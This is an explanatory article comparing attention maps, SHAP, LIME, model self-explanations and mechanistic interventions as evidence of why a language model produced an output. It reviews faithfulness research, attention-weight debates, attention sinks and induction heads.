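# Attention maps, SHAP, LIME and model-written explanations as evidence about language models, compared with mechanistic methods

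## What it takes to explain a language model's output

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given everything before it. Chat assistants and coding tools run on such models, which produce long answers by repeating this step many times. Interpretability, or explainability, is the branch of machine learning that tries to account for what these networks do.

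People who want to know why a model gave a particular answer usually rely on one of a few kinds of evidence. An attention map shows how heavily the network weights each earlier word while it processes a later one. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) give each word of the prompt an attribution score, a number for its contribution to the output. A model can also explain its own answer in prose. In mechanistic methods, researchers change the network's internal activations during a run and observe the effect on the output. How much any of these methods explains depends on what the network computes and on what the person asking wants to know.

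### One forward pass

Most current language models are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer's computation as a series of additions to a running vector. One complete run of that computation is called a forward pass.

Before a language model processes the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up each token's embedding, a vector, in a table with one row for every token in its vocabulary, and it also takes in the token's position. The result is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the stream as a communication channel that all the model's components share. Each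 component reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back.

The components sit in layers, and each layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. (A normalisation step rescales the vector before each block.) The attention block moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads, and at position $i$ a head adds this to the stream:

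$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j\, W_{OV}$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream vector at position $j$, $W_{OV}$ is a matrix learned in training, and $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The head computes these weights by using a separate pair of matrices to compare the vector at $i$ with the vector at each position up to $i$, then scaling the results to be positive and sum to 1. The weights therefore determine where the head takes information from, while $W_{OV}$ determines what it takes and what it writes.

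The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a non-linear function, multiplies the outputs by a second matrix, and adds the resulting vector to the stream. Researchers call the outputs of the non-linear function neuron activations.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at the final position into a logit, or raw score, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities. If "Paris" has a logit of 5 and "Rome" a logit of 3, "Paris" is about 7.4 times as probable, and logits of 105 and 103 would give the same ratio. Researchers therefore often measure a model's preference between two answers by the logit difference. Software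 picks the next token, often at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Because every component adds to the same stream, Ferrando and colleagues can write the logit for "Paris" as a sum, with one term for each attention head, one for each feed-forward block and one for the original embedding. The sum is exact only if one treats the scale of the final normalisation as a constant. Each term measures only a component's direct contribution. The output of a head in layer 3 also feeds every later layer, and the sum counts that indirect influence in the terms of other components.

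Anyone who has a language model's weights can print every number in its computation, but it is hard to identify which numbers matter to a given output and describe them in terms a person could understand.

### Three questions in one "why"

"Why did it say that?" can be a question about the input. For example, someone whose loan application a model rejected may want to know whether their postcode made a difference. The answer to such a question is a part of the prompt, and we can test it by changing that part and running the model again.

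A question about a model's output can also be a question about the process inside the network. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, use the example of a model that refuses a user's request. The refusal may depend on something like an internal concept of toxicity, or on a superficial correlate, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. Both would produce the same refusals on many prompts. Mueller and colleagues argue that a model that relies on the concept is far more likely to behave safely on new requests, so a developer has good reason to care which of the two the model uses.

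A person may instead want reasons that would justify the answer. A doctor who reads a suggested diagnosis may mostly want to know whether the symptoms support it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating a model's self-explanations as arguments for a human decision-maker to assess. An argument can be sound whatever process wrote it, and the doctor can check this one using medical knowledge, without access to the network. The paper also holds that nobody can safely act on an explanation that misreports the model. This is surely right when the action depends on how the model works, for example when a developer wants to repair a fault or a rejected applicant wants to contest the grounds of a decision. It is less clear for the doctor, who can check the argument against the patient.

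### Why a convincing explanation need not be true

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that earlier work had often run together. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that actually led to the model's prediction. ("Reasoning" here covers any computation that leads to an output.)

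It is easy to build a system that gives plausible explanations with no claim to faithfulness. A developer can train a second component on explanations that humans wrote and have it produce a similar text for each decision the first component makes. These texts will look like good explanations because the training rewards that, but nothing in the setup ties them to the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real grounds. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

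An explanation can help users without accurately describing how the model reached its answer. "Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" illustrates this with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words in the input when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more persuasive, so they trust the model more often when it is right, and their performance improves. But because the highlights are random, they don't show which tokens mattered to the answer.

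Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings should not be used to test faithfulness. To recognise a faithful explanation, people would have to understand the model already, and then they would not need the explanation. Explanations should also be as faithful for a model's mistakes as for its correct answers, so a faithful explanation may look absurd because it reflects faulty reasoning. Ratings of plausibility can also mislead. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a layperson may find a medical explanation convincing because of its technical vocabulary, while a doctor spots the flaw in it. They also cite studies in which people found models' self-explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong.

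Without human ratings, researchers need some other handle on a process they cannot observe in human terms. Jacovi and Goldberg find that existing tests rest on three assumptions, which they report without endorsing:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning.
- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent of each other.

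Herrewijnen and colleagues object to all three for large language models. The same model can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs. Removing a comma can change a prediction, so it is hard to define a "similar input". And a model may still predict a sentiment after an experimenter has deleted every word that carries sentiment. These are fair objections to particular tests, but they do not make faithfulness meaningless. The last case could equally be evidence against any explanation that had attributed the prediction to the deleted words.

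An explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so it will always depart from the model on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask for degrees of faithfulness rather than a binary judgment. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but useless for question answering, or reliable only in one region of inputs.

### Three rungs of evidence

A claim about why a model did something is a causal claim, and causal claims differ in how much evidence they need. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, borrow a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with three rungs that run from association to intervention to counterfactual. Evidence on one rung does not support claims on a higher one. The paper illustrates all three rungs with the refusal of harmful requests.

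At the level of association, a researcher only observes. She labels prompts by whether the model refused them, records the activations at some layer and trains a probe, a small classifier, to predict refusal from those activations. If the probe succeeds, she can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal or that the model represents it there. An earlier layer might encode something else that affects both the recorded activations and the refusal. Joshi and colleagues cite experiments in which probes fitted randomly assigned labels, and work that found no correlation between how easily a probe extracts a property and how much the model's task depends on it.

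To get interventional evidence, the researcher overwrites the representation at that layer with a value she chooses, runs the rest of the computation, and compares how often the model refuses with and without the change. If the rate differs, she may say that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions she tested. The result doesn't show that she has found the only refusal mechanism, since other routes through the network might have the same effect, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals.

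A counterfactual claim is about a single case that has already happened. For example, if a jailbreak prompt made a model comply, a counterfactual claim would be that a particular change to the activations would have made the model refuse. If properly supported, the claim holds for that forward pass, but applying it to other prompts requires further assumptions.

Counterfactuals are harder than interventions because one has to specify what stays the same. The standard method is to infer the background conditions of the actual case, make the change, and work out the result with those conditions held fixed. In a language model, the random choice of tokens is one such condition. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and "Rome" 0.4, and produces "Paris". A researcher alters an activation, samples again and gets "Rome". The alteration may have caused the switch, or the random draw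 may just have been different.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) shows how to keep the randomness of sampling the same when comparing a model with an altered version of it. One can sample from a model by adding a random number, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to each logit and choosing the token with the largest total. This reproduces the softmax probabilities exactly, and once the random numbers are fixed, so is the text. Given an observed text, the method infers random numbers that could have produced it and reuses them in the altered model. When Ravfogel and colleagues did this with GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b, interventions meant to change one thing, such as gender, also altered unrelated completions. The result depends on the sampling procedure assumed, because two procedures can give the same probabilities before and after every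 intervention but different texts for the altered model in a given case.

The difficulty is smaller than Joshi and colleagues suggest when the claim is about the logits of a single forward pass. A forward pass involves no sampling, so rerunning the same prompt with one activation replaced gives the logits that this replacement would have produced. Their caution matters more when the claim is about a concept. Replacing a vector changes everything it encoded, which may be more than "toxicity", and later layers may process the substitute in ways they never process ordinary activations.

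In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method supports. They call these potential gaps, because a verb such as "encodes" may be a habit of the field rather than a causal claim. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) similarly caution that attribution scores often measure local sensitivity rather than the effect of a change a person would care about, and that written reasoning may be unconnected to the computation behind the answer. They work for Guide Labs, which builds models to be interpretable from the start, so they stand to benefit if the alternatives fall short.

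### Changing the input and changing the inside

An experimenter can intervene on a language model by editing only the prompt, or by keeping the prompt and editing an activation partway through the forward pass. Activation patching, for example, replaces an activation with its value from a different run.

SHAP and LIME do the former. Both run the model on many versions of a prompt with parts removed or replaced, then condense the results into a score for each part. Researchers disagree about how to classify these methods. Ferrando and colleagues call both perturbation-based and relate them directly to causal interventions. Mueller and colleagues describe LIME as correlational. Joshi and colleagues classify both as association because neither intervenes on the process that generated the data, although their table of the three rungs lists changes to the prompt as interventions. The disagreement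 mostly goes away if one separates the runs from the scores. Each run on an edited prompt is an intervention on the model's input and shows what that edit does. The score is an average of many such results or a line fitted to them, and it may not predict the effect of any one edit.

Either way, what the experimenter learns is how outputs depend on inputs. With the refusing model she could delete the mention of a demographic group and find that the refusal disappears. That would be good evidence that the mention mattered in that prompt. It would leave open what happened in between, whether the words fed an internal estimate of toxicity or triggered the refusal by a shorter route. Mueller and colleagues call the intermediate steps mediators. To measure the importance of one, a researcher keeps the input $x$, sets the mediator $z$ to another value $z_2$, and compares some measure $m$ of the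 output with its value in the normal run:

$$\text{indirect effect} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \text{do}(z = z_2))$$

Here $z_1$ is the value $z$ takes without intervention, and "do" marks a value the experimenter imposes. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a central aim of this research as finding sets of neurons that completely mediate the effect of a change in the input, meaning that the whole effect passes through them.

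### The "not bad" scores

A very small invented example makes the difference concrete. Imagine a model that scores the sentiment of a text, with positive numbers for praise and negative numbers for criticism. The score might be the logit difference between the tokens "positive" and "negative". The model gives these results:

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 |
| not | −0.2 |
| bad | −0.8 |
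| not bad | +0.4 |

Deleting "bad" from "not bad" lowers the score from +0.4 to −0.2, so "bad" raised the score of that text by 0.6. Yet "bad" alone scores −0.8, which is 0.8 below the empty text. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the effect of "bad" after "not", and the second measures its effect with no other words present.

An observer who relied on association could make a worse mistake. Deleting "bad" does not raise this review's score, but she might conclude that the word lowered it, because in a large set of reviews, those that contain "bad" probably have lower scores on average.

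The assumption that parts of an input contribute independently also fails. The two words' separate scores add up to −1.0, but together the words score +0.4, so the combination accounts for the difference of 1.4. A method that reports one number per word has to allocate that 1.4 among the words, and the four scores don't determine how.

They also do not reveal the process. One program could store the table above and look up each text. Another could add −0.2 for "not" and −0.8 for "bad", then add 1.4 whenever "not" stands directly before "bad". The two programs compute their outputs differently but agree on every text in the table, so deleting words from "not bad" cannot distinguish them. Intervening inside the programs does. If we set the stored value for "bad" to zero, the program that looks up whole texts still gives "not bad" +0.4, while the program that adds gives it +1.2.

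## What attention weights show

Deleting words from a prompt cannot distinguish two programs that give the same outputs, which is a reason to look inside the network. The easiest internal view to get is an attention map. It shows the attention weights of one head, or an average over several heads, usually as a heat map over the words of the prompt. Software can save these weights during an ordinary forward pass with little overhead. People tend to read the most heavily weighted words as the ones the answer depended on. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) reports that attention maps remain a common tool for debugging and analysing models, despite a long dispute over whether they explain anything.

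The weights are an exact record of one step in the computation. The dispute is about what they imply for the model's answer.

### Queries, keys and values

At each position, an attention head multiplies the residual stream vector $x$ by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V$$

Some models also add a fixed learned vector, or bias, to each of these. The head then scores position $j$ for position $i$ by taking the dot product of the query at $i$ and the key at $j$, which is large when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions. It divides each score by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a key, so that long vectors do not produce extreme scores. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

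$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

An attention weight is a share of a fixed total, so it has meaning only relative to the other tokens in the prompt. If there are only two tokens, with scores of 4.2 and 2.0, their weights are 0.9 and 0.1. A third token with a high score would lower both.

Finally, the head adds up the values in proportion to the weights and multiplies the result by an output projection $W_O$, which converts it to the size of the residual stream:

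$$o_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

In an attention head, queries and keys affect only the attention weights. An attention map shows these weights, which are half of what the head does. It leaves out the values and the output projection, whose matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, together make up $W_{OV}$.

### Weight and contribution

Suppose a head gives token A a weight of 0.9 and token B a weight of 0.1. Suppose also that, at full weight, A's value vector would raise the logit difference between two answers by 0.05 after the output projection, and B's would raise it by 3.0.

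| Token | Attention weight | Push at full weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| B | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.30 |

The head raises the logit difference by 0.345. Token B receives a tenth of the attention weight but accounts for about 87% of this increase.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, looked for this kind of mismatch in BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions and predicts masked words. Instead of the weight alone, they measured the length of the weighted vector $a_{ij}\,x_j W_{OV}$ (with the bias included). They used 992 Wikipedia passages, with a special separator token after each paragraph. Earlier work had found that many BERT heads give separators very large weights, although separators have almost no content. They found that the vectors multiplied by those weights were short. For separators, the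 rank correlation between the attention weight and the length of the unweighted vector was −0.69, so a large weight usually went with a small vector and the two largely cancelled. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, but their attention weights were almost unrelated to frequency, so an attention map alone would not show that common words contribute less.

The same correction improved word alignments taken from a German-to-English translation model. The researchers matched each English word to the German word with the largest weight, then to the one with the longest weighted vector. In the best layer, the error rate against human alignments fell from 29.8% to 25.0%. A standard alignment program, fast_align, had an error rate of 28.4%. Agreement with human alignments is partly a test of plausibility, but a translation model has to carry information from a source word to its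 translation, so human alignments are a reasonable guide to what this model needs.

A long vector can still have little influence on the answer. It may raise the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" equally, which leaves the difference between them unchanged, or it may change something unrelated to either. The figures in the table measure how far each weighted vector extends in the direction that separates the two answers. They include only the head's direct contribution.

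We also can't infer the effect of removing a token from its contribution. If we delete token A and B's vectors stay the same, B gets all the weight and the total push on the logit difference rises from 0.345 to 3.0. A contributed only 0.045, but removing it raises the logit difference by 2.655 because A's large weight had kept B's weight small. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from A's contribution that removing it would have little effect. A reader who concluded from the weight of 0.9 that A mattered would be right, though probably not for the reason they had in mind.

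### What a position stands for in later layers

An attention map labels each position with a word, but a head in layer 10 operates on residual stream vectors that nine layers have already added to. By then, the vector at the position of "bank" may encode that "river" came earlier, or something about the whole sentence. A large weight on that position could therefore mean that the head takes in information about "river".

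A model that generates text also uses each position to predict the next token. Kobayashi and colleagues saw this in their translation model. When the latest English word was "a" and the next was going to be "student", heads in early layers gave most weight to the German word for "a", while heads in later layers gave most weight to the German word for "student".

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace weights in later layers back to the input tokens. Both begin by averaging the heads in each layer into one matrix of weights $A$, and then mix in the identity matrix $I$ to allow for the residual stream, which carries each position's vector forward unchanged:

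$$\hat{A} = 0.5\,A + 0.5\,I$$

Attention rollout treats the entries of $\hat{A}$ as proportions and multiplies the matrices of successive layers together. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) describes the product as a sum over paths, where each path from an input token to a later position contributes the product of the weights along it. Suppose that in a two-token prompt, the second position gives the first a weight of 0.6 and itself 0.4 in both of two layers. The correction changes these weights to 0.3 and 0.7. Information from the first token can move to the second position in layer 1 and stay there, or stay at the first position in layer 1 and move in layer 2. The two paths give 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.51. Rollout therefore attributes just over half of what is at the second position after two layers to the first token.

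Attention flow treats the same numbers as capacities, like the widths of pipes, and computes the most that could pass from each input token to the later position. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so each of the first token's two routes can carry 0.3, and its flow is 0.6. The second token's flow is 0.7. The flows do not sum to 1 because each token's maximum is computed separately.

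Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer transformer they had trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should agree with "key" rather than "cabinets". They replaced each token with an "unknown" marker, ranked the tokens by how much this changed the probability of the correct answer, and compared that ranking with the ranking by attention. For raw attention weights, the rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, 0.10 in the second, slightly negative in the third and fourth, and 0.29 in the last. Rollout and flow reached 0.71 and 0.70 in the last layer.

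That is a large improvement, but it did not carry over to DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, which classified the sentiment of film reviews. There, the methods were compared with another measure of importance, the input gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as a token's vector changes slightly. The correlation was 0.09 for raw attention in the last layer, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, all too weak to be of much use. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) also objects that Abnar and Zuidema never tested the methods against judgments of relevance that were independent of the model.

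Such failures are unsurprising given the assumptions behind rollout and flow. Both methods ignore the values, the output projection and the feed-forward blocks. They weight the residual stream and the attention block equally in every layer, whatever the sizes of the vectors. Their results also don't depend on which answer is being explained, so they are the same whether one asks why the model preferred "is" to "are" or "is" to "was". Abnar and Zuidema acknowledge these simplifications and warn that in models where tokens can't attend to later ones, such as GPT-style models, both methods will be biased towards the earliest tokens unless one corrects for it.

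### Attention sinks

Early tokens attract a lot of attention weight regardless of their content. Su, Zhang and colleagues call a token an attention sink if it receives very high weight but carries little information. Their survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), cites a finding that in LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token gets the largest weight in 98% of attention heads. BERT's separator tokens are also sinks, and image models have sinks on patches of plain background.

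A common explanation is that the softmax function forces a head's weights to sum to 1, even when nothing in the prompt matches its query. If some token reliably has a high score and a short value vector, the head can put its weight there and produce almost no output, as with token A in the invented example. Kobayashi and colleagues found short vectors for BERT's separator tokens, which fits this account.

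In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) intervened on the model to find out what produces its attention sink. They used the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and 300 texts of 40 tokens each, drawn equally from film reviews, mathematics problems and code. Across the layers they studied, the attention weight from positions in the second half of a text to the first position averaged 0.563, compared with about 0.03 if attention were spread evenly.

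GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position, the positional encoding, to the token's embedding. The researchers changed one thing at a time and measured the weight on the first position again:

| Intervention | Average weight on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Give the first position the second position's encoding | 0.017 |
| Set the query biases to zero | 0.251 |
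| Zero three chosen columns of each key matrix | 0.367 |
| Zero three random columns of each key matrix | 0.563 |

Changing the first word's position signal nearly eliminated the attention sink, the high attention given to the first position. Removing all information about which word came first had almost no effect. Ran-Milo and colleagues trace the sink through the model. The feed-forward block in the first layer turns the first position's encoding into a vector with a few very large entries. Key matrices in later layers map those entries to a vector that aligns with the query bias. Because that bias is the same at every position, every position gives the first one a high score.

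In GPT-2, then, if a map puts more than half the weight on "The" at the start of a prompt, that weight is not evidence about the word "The". Many architectures lack at least one of the three components but still have sinks, so Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different models must produce sinks in different ways. They did not test what the sink is for, and the idea that heads use it to write nothing rests on other evidence.

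People who draw attention maps can leave out the first token and rescale the remaining weights. This makes the map easier to read but hides how small those weights were. If the first token has 0.9 of the weight, rescaling turns a weight of 0.05 on another token into 0.5.

### The case against attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019) made the best-known argument about attention maps in *Attention is not Explanation*. They objected to highlighting heavily weighted words as the ones "responsible" for a prediction. They reasoned that if the weights explained the prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

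Most of their experiments used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text one word at a time in both directions, updating a running state. It produces one vector per word, and each vector can depend on the whole text. A single attention layer then averages these vectors, and a final layer makes the prediction. The tasks included classifying reviews, news articles and hospital records, answering questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

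Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by input gradient and by the effect of deleting each word. They compared the attention ranking with each of the other two using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation with gradients was 0.37 on IMDB film reviews. Elsewhere it ranged from 0.08 for one class of messages in a set about baseball and hockey (0.13 for the other class) to 0.47 for one class of hospital records. Correlations with the effect of deletion were similar.

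They also tested a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer averages the vectors. Its correlation was about 0.65 on IMDB and 0.84 on one of the question-answering tasks, where the LSTM's was 0.17. This is probably because the vector labelled "waste" in the simpler network depends only on the word "waste". In the LSTM, as in the later layers of a transformer, each vector also carries information from other words, so the map's labels are misleading.

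Jain and Wallace concede that neither gradients nor deletion is ground truth, and that long texts contain many irrelevant words whose ranking is mostly noise. But that noise should affect every comparison, and gradients and deletion still agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with attention, except on the sentence-pair task.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test. They asked only whether attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, not whether those vectors still correspond to words. They trained networks to sort questions by topic and to predict review ratings. They then set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed.

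Removing the most heavily weighted item usually changed the output more than removing a random one, but in most cases the difference was small. In the main architecture tested, whose final attention layer assigns weights to sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class in roughly 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset. This doesn't necessarily count against attention, because a review may say in several sentences that the film was bad, so that no single sentence is needed for the prediction.

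Serrano and Smith removed items from the top of the ranking down until the prediction changed. The better the ranking, the fewer removals this should take. Attention usually beat a random order, but ranking by gradient worked better. In every model with an encoder that mixes information between words, the gradient order changed the prediction first in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. Often the prediction changed only after a large fraction of the items had been removed, even in texts with hundreds of words. In networks without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This matches Jain and Wallace's results with their simpler network, and suggests that mixing before the attention layer causes much of attention's worse performance in the other models.

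### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace's more famous experiments changed the attention weights. They kept the vectors fixed, shuffled the weights among the words 100 times for each text, and recorded the median change in the prediction. For many texts the change was tiny, even when one word had held most of the weight. Then, for each text, they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while leaving the output almost unchanged (within 0.01 for classification tasks). The weights they found often differed from the originals by nearly the maximum possible amount.

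One of Jain and Wallace's examples is a negative review in which the LSTM gives much of its attention weight to "waste", in the phrase "what a waste of time". The model's predicted probability that the review is positive is 0.01, and it stays at 0.01 when nearly all the weight is moved to the word "was". They comment that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

As a simplified example, suppose the vector at every position would, on its own, give a score of −4.6, or a probability of about 0.01. Any weighted average of these scores is also −4.6, so every possible set of attention weights gives the same prediction. The LSTM may have encoded the negative prediction in all its vectors before the attention layer averaged them.

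One exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records. Changing the weights did change the prediction for patients with the diagnosis, probably because a few words in the record are enough to identify the condition, and moving weight away from them removes that evidence.

### What the reply defeats

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the evidence that attention correlates poorly with other measures, but they object to the experiments on alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights from the text, using parameters learned jointly with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed this computation and inserted weights that the network would never have produced, chosen separately for each text. Their success is unsurprising, because they had an average of 179 words to weight and only a single number to preserve. Even if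 other weights could lead to the same prediction, the weights the network used can still explain how it got there, since an explanation need not be the only possible one.

They proposed four tests of their own, on the same kind of LSTM and the classification tasks.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained versions of the network with equal weights on all words. Performance barely changed on the two news datasets. On one, the F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) went from 0.964 to 0.960. A network that does as well without learned attention can't depend much on its attention weights, so finding that those weights are replaceable is weak evidence about attention in general. They therefore dropped both datasets from the remaining tests.

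Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained the same network eight times from different random starting points, to see how much attention varies when no one is trying to change it. On short film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), attention was surprisingly stable. For patients without diabetes, it varied a great deal between runs, so it seems less remarkable that Jain and Wallace found very different weights for those patients.

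For the third test, they took the LSTM's attention weights and imposed them on a much simpler network that processes each word on its own. If the weights pick out informative words, they should help. The fourth test was to train complete alternative networks that made nearly the same predictions as the original with different attention, so that the weights came from a working model and not from a search on each text. They then imposed those weights on the simple network as well. The F1 scores were:

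| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | IMDB | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.902 | 0.831 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.879 | 0.822 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
| Simple network, the LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
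| Simple network, an alternative LSTM's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

The simple network performed better with the original LSTM's weights than with the weights it learned itself. It mostly did much worse with the alternative weights, and on both sets of film reviews it did worse with them than with equal weights. The exception was the Anaemia dataset, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to the data being unbalanced and to the alternative model's attention staying closer to the original.

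The model's attention weights carry information about which words are relevant to the task, so they are not arbitrary, even though a different set of weights would give the same output.

That claim is about the words and the task, however, and people who look at an attention map usually want to know about the model. On that question, the results for the alternative networks favour Jain and Wallace. The alternative network for IMDB scored 0.905, as good as the original, but its attention weights were a poor guide to the informative words. A network can evidently attend to one set of words and get its information from another, and this can't be detected from its accuracy. Developers can even train a model so that its attention maps mislead people. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say that the alternatives should give pause to anyone who looks for "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model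 in its attention.

The shuffling experiments still support a narrower conclusion. The network would not have produced the shuffled weights, but the same is true of most interventions inside a model, and they can still show whether a component made a difference. If an LSTM classifies a review as negative under almost any weights, then "it classified the review as negative because it attended to *waste*" is false for that review, at least if "because" means that the choice of weights mattered. The experiment cannot show that "waste" was unimportant, since the word may have had its effect earlier, when the LSTM computed the vectors to which the weights are applied.

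Attention weights agree only weakly with other measures of which words matter in recurrent networks, but fairly well in networks that do not mix information before the attention layer.

Results also depend on the task. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) reports that attention weights were essential to the model's reasoning in tasks on pairs of sequences, such as a question and a passage. Jain and Wallace's data partly support this. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that shuffling the weights considerably affected the LSTM's output when it answered questions about CNN news articles. To pick a name out of a passage, the network has to take most of its information from the right place. Yet the correlation between attention weights and gradients on that task was only 0.20, so weights can matter to the output and still rank individual words badly.

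### Transformers

Nearly all of these tests used recurrent networks with a single attention layer over the text, or one over words and another over sentences. Serrano and Smith say that they did not test self-attention, the kind transformers use, and that it might behave differently.

Attention maps probably do worse in a transformer because it has many heads in many layers, so any one map covers a small part of the computation. Each layer also mixes information between positions again, and the residual stream and feed-forward blocks carry and change information that no map shows. The fall from 0.69 to 0.10 between the first and second layers of Abnar and Zuidema's model suggests that raw weights can quickly stop tracking the importance of input tokens.

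In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) tried to use attention to study how language models represent abstraction, for example whether some head links "Labradoodle" to "dog". Following the usual procedure, they extracted maps from every head and layer, picked out the strongest links and compared them with known relations between words. They then checked the assumptions behind this procedure. By the middle layers, the vector at a token's position no longer pointed in a direction close to the token's original embedding. When they shuffled the token embeddings, added noise to the attention scores or swapped positions, the maps still looked as if they showed linguistic structure.

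The second result is more damaging, because if a map still looks meaningful after someone has scrambled the input, its appearance is no evidence that it reflects a relation between the words. But Abdelhalim and colleagues give no numbers for either attention result, and they show an attention map only for BERT. It is therefore hard to say how often maps of scrambled input would mislead a careful reader, or whether the same holds for a large current model.

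A vector can also turn away from the original embedding while the token's identity remains recoverable from it, so a change of direction is limited evidence that the identity has been lost. Mondal and Jagtap describe work by Voita and colleagues, who tracked how much information each layer retains about the input token. In models trained like BERT, the early layers lost some of the token's identity as they took in context, and the final layers rebuilt it because such a model has to output the word that belongs at each position. In models that predict the next token, information about the current token fades as the model forms its prediction. How much a vector reveals about its token therefore depends on the layer and on what the model was trained to do.

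An attention weight near zero often supports a firmer conclusion than a large one. If a head gives position 5 a weight of 0.0001 and the value vector there is of ordinary size, the head took almost nothing directly from that position. Information from the fifth token may still have arrived through other positions or other heads, but the small weight rules out one route. Researchers can combine many such results to narrow down how information travelled through the model.

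### Induction heads

Attention maps have been most useful as a source of hypotheses that researchers then tested by other means. The best example is *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic.

When a text mentions "Ana Petrov" and "Ana" appears again some pages later, certain heads in many transformers give a large weight at the second "Ana" to "Petrov", the token that followed the first "Ana". They do the same with random sequences of tokens, so the pattern cannot depend on grammar or knowledge of names. It suggests that these heads, called induction heads, look up what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the logit for it.

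The map alone cannot establish this, because it doesn't show the head's output. The team at Anthropic had already worked out the rest of the computation from the weight matrices of small models without feed-forward blocks. A head in an earlier layer adds information about the preceding token to each position, so the position of "Petrov" records that "Ana" came before it. The induction head's query at the second "Ana" matches that record in the key at "Petrov", so the head attends to "Petrov". Its value and output matrices then raise the logit of the token it attends to.

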